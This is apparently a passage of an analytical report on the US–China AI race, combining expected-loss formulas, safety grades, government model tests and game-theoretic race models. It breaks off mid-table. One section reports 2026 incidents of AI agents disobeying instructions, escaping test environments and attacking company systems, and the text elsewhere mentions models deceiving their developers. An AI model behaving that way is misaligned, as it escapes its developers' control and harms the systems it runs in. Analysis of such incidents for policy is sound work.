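*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the researchers' question. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence because the models learned from much of the same writing, which makes their median closer to a summary of published opinion than to 241 separate judgements.

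Some higher estimates are for smaller disasters. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as one. That is about a third of one percent of annual US economic output, so the estimate can't be used as own risk in the formula. They also gave a 16.6 percent chance of catastrophe from companies or states rushing out unsafe systems to stay ahead of competitors.

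*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes a risk of only 1 percent over about a decade and still finds that spending 15.8 percent of national income to reduce it would be justified. Its model does not include a rival state. If own risk were 1 percent and rival risk 1.5 percent in the worked example, the expected loss from Chinese dominance would be more than five times the expected loss from catastrophe. American developers would still create 73 percent of the catastrophe risk, but there would be much less risk to remove.

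The example's total of 11 percent lies between the researchers' median and mean estimates. But each researcher gave one figure for AI as a whole, not separate figures for American and Chinese AI. Evidence about the ratio of the risk from a country's own developers to the risk from its rival's therefore has to come from how the developers behave.

### AI agents that escaped their limits in 2026

During 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) repeatedly got past limits that developers had set. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, described American cases in a September essay, *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026). In these cases, agents disobeyed instructions, broke out of supposedly secure environments, took control of internal systems and hacked into companies.

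Chinese models have done similar things. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that, according to an American security firm, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 escaped from a British government testing environment. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had comparable breaches. MiniMax, another Chinese company, found that its M4 model could combine software flaws to escape from its test environment and attack the company's own systems. Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax then strengthened its defences.

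Such incidents fall far short of the loss of control in the formula, because people could still correct the systems or shut them down. But they make it harder to argue that the risk from a country's own developers is close to zero, because the companies that failed to contain these agents include some of those most likely to build advanced AI.

Counting incidents is a poor way to compare the two countries, because American companies publish much more about their failures. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, and that only nine of those 31 had results available by launch. The companies may have run tests privately. If American companies disclosed half of their incidents and Chinese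 companies disclosed one in twenty, a public record of 20 American incidents and two Chinese ones would mean that each country had 40.

American companies also have several times as much computing power, so they can run more agents and will have more incidents even if each agent is equally safe. Open release partly offsets the difference in disclosure, because anyone can download a Chinese model and examine it. American companies mostly choose who may test their best models and can keep the strongest ones in-house. Outsiders reported the Kimi K3 escape, which they couldn't have done without access to the model.

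Hyams, who sits on the board of a political committee that campaigns for AI guardrails, concludes that the main danger is reckless acceleration at home, and calls the claim that slowing down would hand China the lead a "self-serving con". In the worked example, most of the danger of losing control does come from a country's own developers. But that doesn't show that a slowdown has no downside, because the downside depends on how much slowing down lowers the country's chance of winning the AI race.

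### Safety practice at American and Chinese companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade leading developers twice a year. The grades below come from its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*. Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for keeping very powerful AI under control.

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Existential safety |
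|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | F |
| xAI | United States | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F |

The three highest-ranked companies are all American, and none of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework (a document stating which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them). But xAI did worse than two of the Chinese companies. On existential safety, the category closest to the risk from a country's own developers, the best grade is a D+, and panelists called even the constructive efforts "entirely inadequate". If no company has a method that would control advanced AI, the difference between a D+ and an F may not matter much.

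Some of the grading also rewards openness. For example, companies get credit for answering the institute's questionnaire, which Alibaba and DeepSeek did not do. The overall grades therefore probably exaggerate how much more dangerous Chinese developers are.

Own risk is an average over the American companies that might arrive first, so differences in risk among them matter. Suppose one careless company has a 10 percent chance of being the American winner and a 40 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, while the others have a risk of about 7 percent. The average is about 10 percent, as in the worked example, and the careless company accounts for about 40 percent of it. A rule that brought that company up to the others' standard would cut own risk by about a third without slowing the others.

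Leading American AI companies have also become less cautious about pausing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their AI approached a danger threshold, and some have made a pause depend on what competitors do. Rivalry therefore causes part of the risk from a country's own developers, though the competitors are often other American companies.

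Chinese practice has changed quickly since the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, lists several steps:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with outside tests of extreme risks, the first major Chinese company to do so.
- DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
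- Alibaba kept the stronger version of its latest model closed.

In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Around the start of December, DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The policy removes one of the institute's main complaints about the company.

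Chinese AI developers also face more outside scrutiny than a year ago. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a Chinese research institute, tests models that companies submit and publicises the results. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites a count by the consultancy Concordia AI of 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025.

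A written policy doesn't prove that a company in either country follows it. The Future of Life Institute says American frameworks also have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical limits and truly independent audits. Still, there is some evidence that rival risk is higher than own risk, but little that it is several times higher. If American developers have an 80 percent chance of arriving first and rival risk is one to two times own risk, they account for 67 to 80 percent of the risk of losing control.

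### What government tests measure

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models, and its results are easier to compare than anything companies publish about themselves. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when set to work as an agent building attacks on known software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

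CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

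These results mostly show how easily a malicious person could misuse Chinese models. They are much weaker evidence about whether a Chinese system would pursue goals of its own, since a model might deceive its developers whether or not it refuses dangerous requests. Anyone who uses the tests as evidence that China is more likely to lose control of advanced AI needs a further argument, such as that a company careless about one danger is probably careless about the other.

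### Misuse of openly released models

The catastrophe loss also includes mass death that people cause on purpose, for example by using AI to design a disease. The formula's weights don't fit this danger well because they assume that only the country that arrives first can cause a catastrophe. A terrorist could use any model that is good enough and will help, even if it isn't the best in the world.

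Chinese companies release most of their strong models as open weights, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, says that removing them from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars. It also says an American developer found the model about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The chairmen favour restrictions on Chinese AI, and the unnamed developer competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's tests of earlier models also support the point about safeguards.

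UK AISI found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind the strongest closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models from 2025. An American company that keeps a dangerous ability behind strict safeguards therefore gives defenders about half a year to prepare before anyone can get a similar ability without the safeguards.

Suppose, again for illustration, that misuse of American models adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and misuse of openly released Chinese models adds 3. American developers would then account for only a quarter of the misuse risk, even though they have an 80 percent chance of arriving first. Their share of the combined risk from misuse and loss of control would fall from 73 to 60 percent.

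American developers account for some of the misuse risk, because they release open weights too. According to CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 percent as many downloads in its first month as OpenAI's gpt-oss had in its own. American developers also contribute unintentionally to Chinese models through distillation, so better protection against it would reduce a risk that the simple calculation assigns entirely to China.

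American businesses now use Chinese models heavily. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports that Airbnb used an Alibaba model for customer service, and that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, reportedly built on one from Moonshot. Their use adds little to the danger from terrorists, who can download the same models anywhere. It matters more for loss of control, because an agent running inside an American company's systems could do harm there whatever country its developers live in.

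The US government can regulate how American companies use such agents, even though it has no authority over Moonshot or Alibaba. It can also reduce the damage from either country's models by preparing for accidents and attacks. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a national strategy should limit a country's exposure to risk from both its own use of AI and other people's. For instance, repairing a flaw in a hospital's software protects the hospital from attackers whether they use American or Chinese models.

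### What a safer rival is worth

Even if a country's own developers were perfectly safe, the risk from Chinese developers would remain. A government that counts only the effects on its own citizens should therefore be willing to spend something to make its rival's AI safer, but less than it would spend on the same improvement at home.

If the rival arrives first, preventing a catastrophe doesn't restore the best outcome. It leaves citizens under a dominant rival, so they gain only D − R. Since the rival arrives first with probability 1 − p:

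Benefit = (1 − p) × (D − R) × cut in rival risk

In the worked example, this is 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14 for each unit of rival risk. Cutting rival risk from 15 to 13 percent reduces the expected loss by 0.0028, while the same two-point cut in own risk reduces it by 0.016, almost six times as much. Eliminating rival risk would reduce the expected loss by 0.021. This is less than the 0.030 that Chinese catastrophes contribute to it, because some of the prevented catastrophes would become cases of Chinese dominance.

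The benefit is zero if foreign dominance is as bad as catastrophe, and negative if dominance is even worse, as Hook believed during the Cold War. Americans who hold Hook's view should hope that a victorious China loses control of its AI, even though that loss of control would kill them too. Few people would accept this when it is stated plainly, which is some evidence that they don't believe dominance is worse than catastrophe (a loss ratio above 1).

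Misuse is different because preventing it doesn't give China a victory when American developers are still ahead. If terrorists are stopped from starting a pandemic with an open Chinese model, citizens avoid the catastrophe and still face the usual risks of the race. In the worked example, cutting the overall chance of such an attack by one percentage point saves about 0.0084, six times as much as cutting rival risk by one point. The benefit is also large at a loss ratio of 1, so even a government that fears China above everything has good reason to want Chinese companies to test their models before releasing them.

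### Whether to publish safety research

Publishing safety research is the simplest way to make a rival safer. Thorbecke argues that American and Chinese researchers could share information about rogue AI without waiting for a treaty. Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie has said that making self-improving AI safe for the whole world will require international cooperation.

Publishing the research might also help Chinese developers move faster, which would make the United States less likely to win. Suppose American developers already use some method, and publishing it would cut rival risk from 15 to 13 percent. The table shows how much win probability the United States could lose before publication did its citizens more harm than good. The last column converts this loss into time, using the same assumptions about the American lead as the estimates of delay.

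| Loss ratio | Benefit of publishing | Loss of win probability that cancels it | Equivalent speed-up for Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0036 | 3.1 points | 4 weeks |
| 0.3 | 0.0028 | 1.0 point | 9 days |
| 0.6 | 0.0016 | 0.3 points | 3 days |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None |

Whether to publish therefore depends on the kind of research. A method for detecting whether a model hides its goals would probably give Chinese developers little extra speed, so the United States should publish it at any plausible loss ratio. A training method that made a model both more obedient and much better at long tasks could easily save them more than nine days. At a loss ratio of 0.3, the case for publishing such a method would be weak unless it cut rival risk by much more than two points. Developers should also withhold details that would help a thief or an escaped AI defeat a particular company's defences.

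Publishing safety research helps only if the rival uses it. Chinese companies' recent interest in outside tests for loss of control suggests that some would, and a growing number of Chinese safety researchers can adapt foreign methods to domestic models. A company in a hurry may still ignore a method that slows it down. Research that makes safety work quicker and less expensive is therefore more likely to spread than research that only shows how much more of that work a company needs to do.

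If Anthropic kept a useful safety method secret, OpenAI and xAI couldn't use it either. Suppose publication also cut average own risk from 10 to 9.5 percent by helping other American companies. That would save another 0.004, more than the whole benefit from a safer China, and would justify publishing even at a loss ratio of 1, provided the research barely sped up Chinese developers.

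## Models in which two states choose once whether to race

The expected-loss formula keeps the rival's behaviour fixed, which can make dropping safety measures look better than it is. In the earlier example of dropping tests, American developers' own risk rises from 10 to 12 percent. If their win probability also rises from 80 to 87 percent, the expected loss to Americans falls from 0.161 to 0.157. But if Chinese developers respond by dropping tests too, the American win probability may return to 80 percent while rival risk rises from 15 to 18 percent. The expected loss is then 0.181, which is higher than it was before either side dropped tests.

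If the American developers had kept their tests while the Chinese developers cut corners, and the American win probability had fallen to 73 percent, the expected loss would have been 0.188. The United States therefore does better by cutting corners whether or not China does, and China may have the same incentive.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and coordination games

In game theory, an equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. A player that starts gains a payoff of 1, but each project threatens both players.

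The table gives one player's payoffs in two versions of the game. In the first, one project causes expected damage of 0.75 to each player, and two projects cause twice as much. In the second, the expected damage to each player is 1.5 whether there are one or two projects.

| Who goes ahead | First version (prisoner's dilemma) | Second version (coordination game) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
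| Only this player | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Both | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only the other player | −0.75 | −1.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, going ahead gives a player a higher payoff whether the other holds back (0.25 rather than 0) or goes ahead (−0.5 rather than −0.75). The only equilibrium is for both to go ahead, although both would prefer that neither did. In the coordination game, or stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other's choice, so both holding back and both going ahead are equilibria.

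The type of game in Conitzer's model depends on whether the dangers from the two projects add together. If they do, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when a project's expected damage is between half its benefit and its full benefit. When the damage is lower, both players gain from going ahead, and when it is higher, each does better to hold back whatever the other does. If a second project adds no danger, the game is never a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a coordination game whenever the damage exceeds the benefit. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between these two cases.

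Conitzer compares the second version to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one tenant lights candles, the other may as well do the same, because a second set won't change whether the house burns down. This seems a crazy way to live, but the tenants could end up doing it out of habit if small candles had always been harmless and the shops then sold only large ones. AI developers who grew used to competing over safer systems might likewise keep competing out of habit when the systems become more dangerous.

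### How much safety each side gives up

In practice a developer can take more or fewer precautions, and *Racing to the Precipice* models this by having each team choose a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. The model allows any number of teams, but two are enough to represent two states.

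When both teams know each other's capability, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake. Suppose enmity (the loss ratio) is 0.3 and the leader is ahead by 0.15. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower has to drop to 0.35 to draw level. Winning at that level is worth 0.35 to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth the same (0.7 × 0.5), so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the follower would gain by overtaking.

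The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.3, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can be completely safe, and one with no lead takes no precautions. Lower enmity lets a leader be safer with the same lead. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply the model to companies that promise to donate part of their winnings. If the winner gave half to causes that everyone valued as highly as their own success, enmity would effectively fall from 0.3 to 0.15, and the leader in the example could be completely safe.

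Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to two teams. When the maximum capability is higher, winning depends more on ability and less on cutting corners.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Disaster risk if teams know no one's capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
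| 0.3 | 1 | 0% | 49% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0% | 14% | 14% |

Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that might be far ahead or far behind has little reason to think that a small cut in safety will decide the race. Once a team knows that it is weak, it takes bigger risks, and a disaster becomes likely if the other team is weak too. When each team knows both capabilities, the danger comes from races where the two are close. Learning the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous in the second row and much less dangerous in the third, so more information does not always raise the risk.

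In this model the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck, so that a state with a lower score sometimes wins. They find that when small leads decide the race, it is more dangerous for states to know each other's capability than to know only their own. When luck matters more, knowing each other's capability is safer, because states that discover a wide gap compete less and states that discover a narrow gap gain less from reducing safety.

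They illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four, so better information might have calmed the race. Better information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed American leaders that the Soviet satellite programme was further along than they had thought, and President Eisenhower sped up the American one. These cases are suggestive, but they mostly show how fast the two states built missiles and satellites, and they give little evidence about how many precautions the states dropped.

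### When racing pays whatever the rival does

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI.

The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A. The other can still adopt the technology later, and receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Both countries also lose c if either accelerates, where c covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

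Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. If both countries keep to the baseline, each expects 6. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. First place is worth 8 more than second, so the country gains 1.6, minus c. In general, the gain before subtracting c is (0.5 − x)(A − B). When this is larger than c, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does.

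| Cost (c) | This country's choice | Payoff if the rival keeps to the baseline | Payoff if the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 6 | 3.4 |
| 1 | Accelerate | 6.6 | 5 |
| 2 | Baseline | 6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | Accelerate | 5.6 | 4 |

At a cost of 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both kept to the baseline. At a cost of 2, they are in a coordination game, and a country that trusts its rival to keep to the baseline will keep to it too.

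Racing is still an equilibrium in the second case, and would be even if c were 1,000. Once one country accelerates, both bear c whether or not the second does too, so the second still gains 1.6 by accelerating. This follows from the assumption that a second accelerating country creates no extra danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among the assumptions that later work could change. If c were 2 with one country accelerating and 4 with both, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 2 by accelerating and 2.4 by keeping to the baseline. Each country would then do better at the baseline pace whatever its rival did.

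The higher the cost c, the less trust a country needs. Keeping to the baseline is the better choice if the chance that the rival does the same is above 1.6 divided by c. This threshold is 80 percent at a cost of 2 and 20 percent at a cost of 8. Two governments that feared a catastrophe enough could both hold back even if each thought the other would probably race. Abraham and colleagues emphasise ways for each country to verify what the other is doing, which would help most when the cost is only a little above 1.6.

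The condition can be expressed roughly in terms of the loss ratio. Accelerating alone adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning, and at a loss ratio of 0.3 this is worth as much as avoiding 6 points of catastrophe risk. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if accelerating adds less than 6 points of risk, and in a coordination game if it adds more. At a loss ratio of 0.1, the threshold is 2 points.

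*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a contest in which the United States and China can also sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but both states choose sabotage in the one-shot game. Adding shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation, as a higher c does in Abraham and colleagues' model.

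### If holding back means that nobody builds it

In Abraham and colleagues' model, one of the countries gets AGI even if both are careful, so both always risk coming second. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, considers an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence. Each country then compares a world without superintelligence to a gamble that ends in either a safe win or a catastrophe.

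If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the gamble is worse than nothing once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Above these thresholds the game is a coordination game, and both countries can rationally keep the agreement as long as each expects the other to. The post is a reply to people such as the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence would fail unless the chance of catastrophe was "well north of 50%".

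The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, because neither country loses if neither builds. But the worse losing would be, the more a country must trust its rival to keep the agreement. Suppose a win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −20, and the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent. If losing to the rival is worth −1, a country should keep the agreement when it thinks the rival is at least 45 percent likely to keep it too. If losing is worth −5, the figure rises to 71 percent. This supports a weaker form of Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that arms control would be unstable because each side fears being left behind.

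### A leader and a follower

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals. Roussel and colleagues allow one to be ahead, and their model has four variables:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage is how much better it is to win safely than to lose safely.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is the harm to both states if the winner loses control.
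- Technological uncertainty determines how reliably the faster state wins.

In the model, each state either races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pauses, which carries none. The 15 percent is a judgement based partly on AI Impacts' survey of researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to disasters as bad as human extinction. The same number also affects how much speed a state gains by racing, because the model makes that gain proportional to the safety given up. Racing recklessly therefore always makes a state much faster in the model, which may not be true of real developers.

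In this model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its AI is certain to be safe. Pausing therefore amounts to developing AI more slowly and removing all the risk. No real moratorium could guarantee safety, so the results are somewhat too favourable to pausing.

The model has four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause. In "Preemption" both race, because each fears being overtaken more than it fears a catastrophe. In "Trust", a coordination game, either both states pause or both race. In "Subversion" only the leader pauses, and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

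In the model's formulas, the winner's advantage and the cost of catastrophe affect the choice only through the loss ratio. The table uses those formulas to show which loss ratios produce each outcome. "Even" means that each state has a 50 percent chance of winning when both choose the same policy, and "80 to 20" means that the leader has an 80 percent chance.

| Starting odds | Technological uncertainty | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
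|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.1 | Above 0.39 | 0.10 to 0.39 | Never | Below 0.10 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Never | 0.24 to 0.25 | Below 0.24 |
| Even | 0.2 | Above 0.57 | 0.32 to 0.57 | Never | Below 0.32 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.2 | Above 0.79 | Never | 0.36 to 0.79 | Below 0.36 |

Roussel and colleagues describe one variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one state always wins, and the variable changes how much racing raises a state's chance of winning. At a loss ratio of 0.3 and odds of winning of 80 to 20, both states race if this uncertainty is 0.1 and both pause if it is 0.2. At 0.1, the follower raises its chance of winning from 20 to 53 percent by racing while the leader pauses. At 0.2, racing raises it to only 35 percent, which is too little to justify the danger.

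Roussel and colleagues expect Preemption mainly when the two states are nearly level. Their formulas support this only in part. In an even race with uncertainty at 0.1, mutual racing is an equilibrium at any loss ratio above 0.10, but between 0.10 and 0.39 so is mutual pausing. At odds of 80 to 20, mutual racing is the only equilibrium at loss ratios above 0.25. A follower within reach of the leader gains the most from racing, and the leader then has to race too. A larger American lead could therefore make an agreement with China harder to keep, until the lead was big enough to discourage China from racing.

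Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would lower the loss ratio and make a joint pause more likely. Most of their evidence is open letters, American polls and safety summits from 2023 and 2024. It shows little about what Chinese leaders believe, which matters because in this model the follower is usually the state that has to be persuaded.

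### Why the results differ

The disagreement is partly about how much speed a state gains by being reckless. If recklessness adds little speed, Abraham and colleagues' game becomes less like a prisoner's dilemma, and Roussel and colleagues' game moves towards a joint pause. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the corresponding change is to raise the maximum capability, which lowers the risk of disaster in every case.

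The models also differ in whether one careful state can make the world safer by itself. In Roussel and colleagues' model, as in Armstrong and colleagues', only the winner's precautions matter, so a state that stays careful while its rival races still prevents a catastrophe if it wins. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries suffer the full loss once either accelerates, even if the careful one gets there first. That is why racing is always an equilibrium in their game but not always in the other two.

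Assuming that only the winner's precautions matter seems more realistic for a loss of control in the winner's laboratory, but Abraham and colleagues' assumption is better for misuse of released models or a war caused by the race.

### Shared beliefs, known payoffs and unified states

In all three models, the players agree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose instead that the United States puts c at 2 in Abraham and colleagues' game and China puts it at 1. China will accelerate whatever the United States does. An American government that knows this will accelerate too, although both countries could have held back if China shared its estimate. One sceptical government is enough to start a race, so evidence that convinces only the more worried side does little to prevent one.

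The players also know each other's payoffs. Even in the versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model where teams don't know each other's capabilities, they know how much their rivals mind losing. Real governments have to guess their rivals' payoffs. If American officials thought there was a 25 percent chance that Chinese leaders dismissed the danger, they could be at most 75 percent confident of Chinese restraint. At a cost of 2 they need 80 percent, so they would race even if the Chinese leaders were just as worried.

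Finally, each model treats a state or team as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow. But American companies also race one another, and each may cut corners even when the country would be better off if they all held back. Two governments could therefore both want to hold back and still end up in a race because neither had made its own companies slow down. Roussel and colleagues add that a governing party facing an election every four years may prefer a policy that brings benefits sooner.

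## Models in which the race unfolds over time

In the one-shot games, each state picks a pace once and keeps to it. Real governments can wait for better safety research, watch what a rival does and change course. Waiting makes a catastrophe less likely if developers use the time well, but it gives the rival a chance to deploy first. Models that include this choice differ sharply on whether a worse catastrophe would slow the race.

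### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states racing to deploy AGI. The game ends when either state deploys. If the AI is safe, the state that deployed it takes the whole prize, but if it isn't, both states suffer the same catastrophe. Only the state that deploys pays the cost of deployment.

Suppose the prize is worth 5, deployment costs 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. The table shows a state's expected payoff for two sizes of catastrophe.

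| | Catastrophe costs each state 100 | Catastrophe costs each state 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −6.5 | −96.5 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −10 | −100 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from going first instead of second | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Going second gives a state no protection from the catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the gain from going first. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

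Both states in the example would do better if neither deployed. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a state deploys to beat its rival even though it expects a net loss. Here the region runs from 1.1 to 12.2. If the catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, it runs from 1.1 to 112. The larger loss greatly raises the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile in itself, but it doesn't change the prize that starts the race. For the same reason, Tan expects a smaller AI disaster to do little to slow the race, unless it leads governments to change the payoffs.

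All this depends on Tan's assumption that if one state waits, its rival deploys AGI with the same chance of catastrophe. In the model, more time for safety research would make AGI safer, but neither state can gain that time by being the only one to wait.

### The same cancellation in the two-loss formula

If own risk and rival risk are equal, the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever arrives first, and winning spares citizens only the dominance loss:

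Value of winning = (1 − risk) × R

The value of winning no longer depends on D. With a risk of 10 percent and R at 0.3, it is 0.27 whether D is 1 or 100.

But D still affects how careful a government should be. Suppose both risks are 10 percent, the win probability is 80 percent, and the testing measure would cut own risk to 8 percent. With D at 1, the measure is worthwhile if it lowers the win probability by less than 5.5 percentage points. If D doubles and R stays the same, the limit rises to 10.3 points, because a worse catastrophe makes each point of safety more valuable without making victory less valuable. Tan's result therefore gives a government no reason to skip a precaution it can take without losing first place.

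When a state believes that its own AI would be safer than its rival's, D affects the calculation again and favours speed, so a government that fears a catastrophe more will race harder. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and calculates it by multiplying D by the rival's risk minus the state's own. In the original worked example, the state's own risk is 10 percent and its rival's is 15 percent, and winning is worth 0.305, of which 0.05 is the premium. Both states may believe that their own AI is safer, although at most one of them can be right.

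### Liability and a shared prize

Tan proposes two remedies that would change the payoffs of finishing first and second. Under the liability scheme, a developer would have to post collateral before deploying AGI and would forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the collateral should be twice the loss that a catastrophe would cause one state, because a planner who cared about both states would count that loss twice. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much if the catastrophe were global ruin, though a smaller sum would still help.

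In Tan's formula, the developer loses the collateral only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, whereas under the scheme as described, the developer loses it for any uncertified deployment. If forfeiture is certain, much less collateral is enough, 20 instead of 200 in the example where the catastrophe costs 100. The harder problem for states is that there is no authority above both the United States and China to hold the money.

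The other remedy is to give the loser part of the prize. With a prize of 5, neither state gains by going first once the loser's share is above 39 percent. Closing the suicide region completely requires a share of about 48 percent. In the two-loss formula, sharing the prize lowers R.

A state would have to believe that a rival with a decisive advantage would still hand over the promised share. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact that both sides have their own reasons to keep. The state that is behind gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries with it.

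### How a leader can afford to pause

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that a higher risk of disaster makes restraint easier to sustain. It models two companies that can each change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily but more slowly than a company at full speed. There is no danger until the more advanced company's AI passes the safety threshold, the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above it, a disaster that ends both companies' profits could happen at any moment, and the risk may rise as the AI gets further ahead of the threshold.

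Only the most advanced AI creates risk, so the leader can reduce the danger by itself. It can race to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. The rival goes at full speed while it is behind. The leader can accept being caught because the rival also wants to avoid a disaster. Once they are level, both do better by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

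Whether this works depends on the risk of disaster compared with the profits from going faster. In the table, a company's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, as in Fudenberg and Koh's examples. The risk is a rate per unit of time.

| Outcome | Risk if safety research moves at half of full speed | Risk if it moves at nine-tenths of full speed |
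|---|---|---|
| Lasting joint restraint is impossible | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
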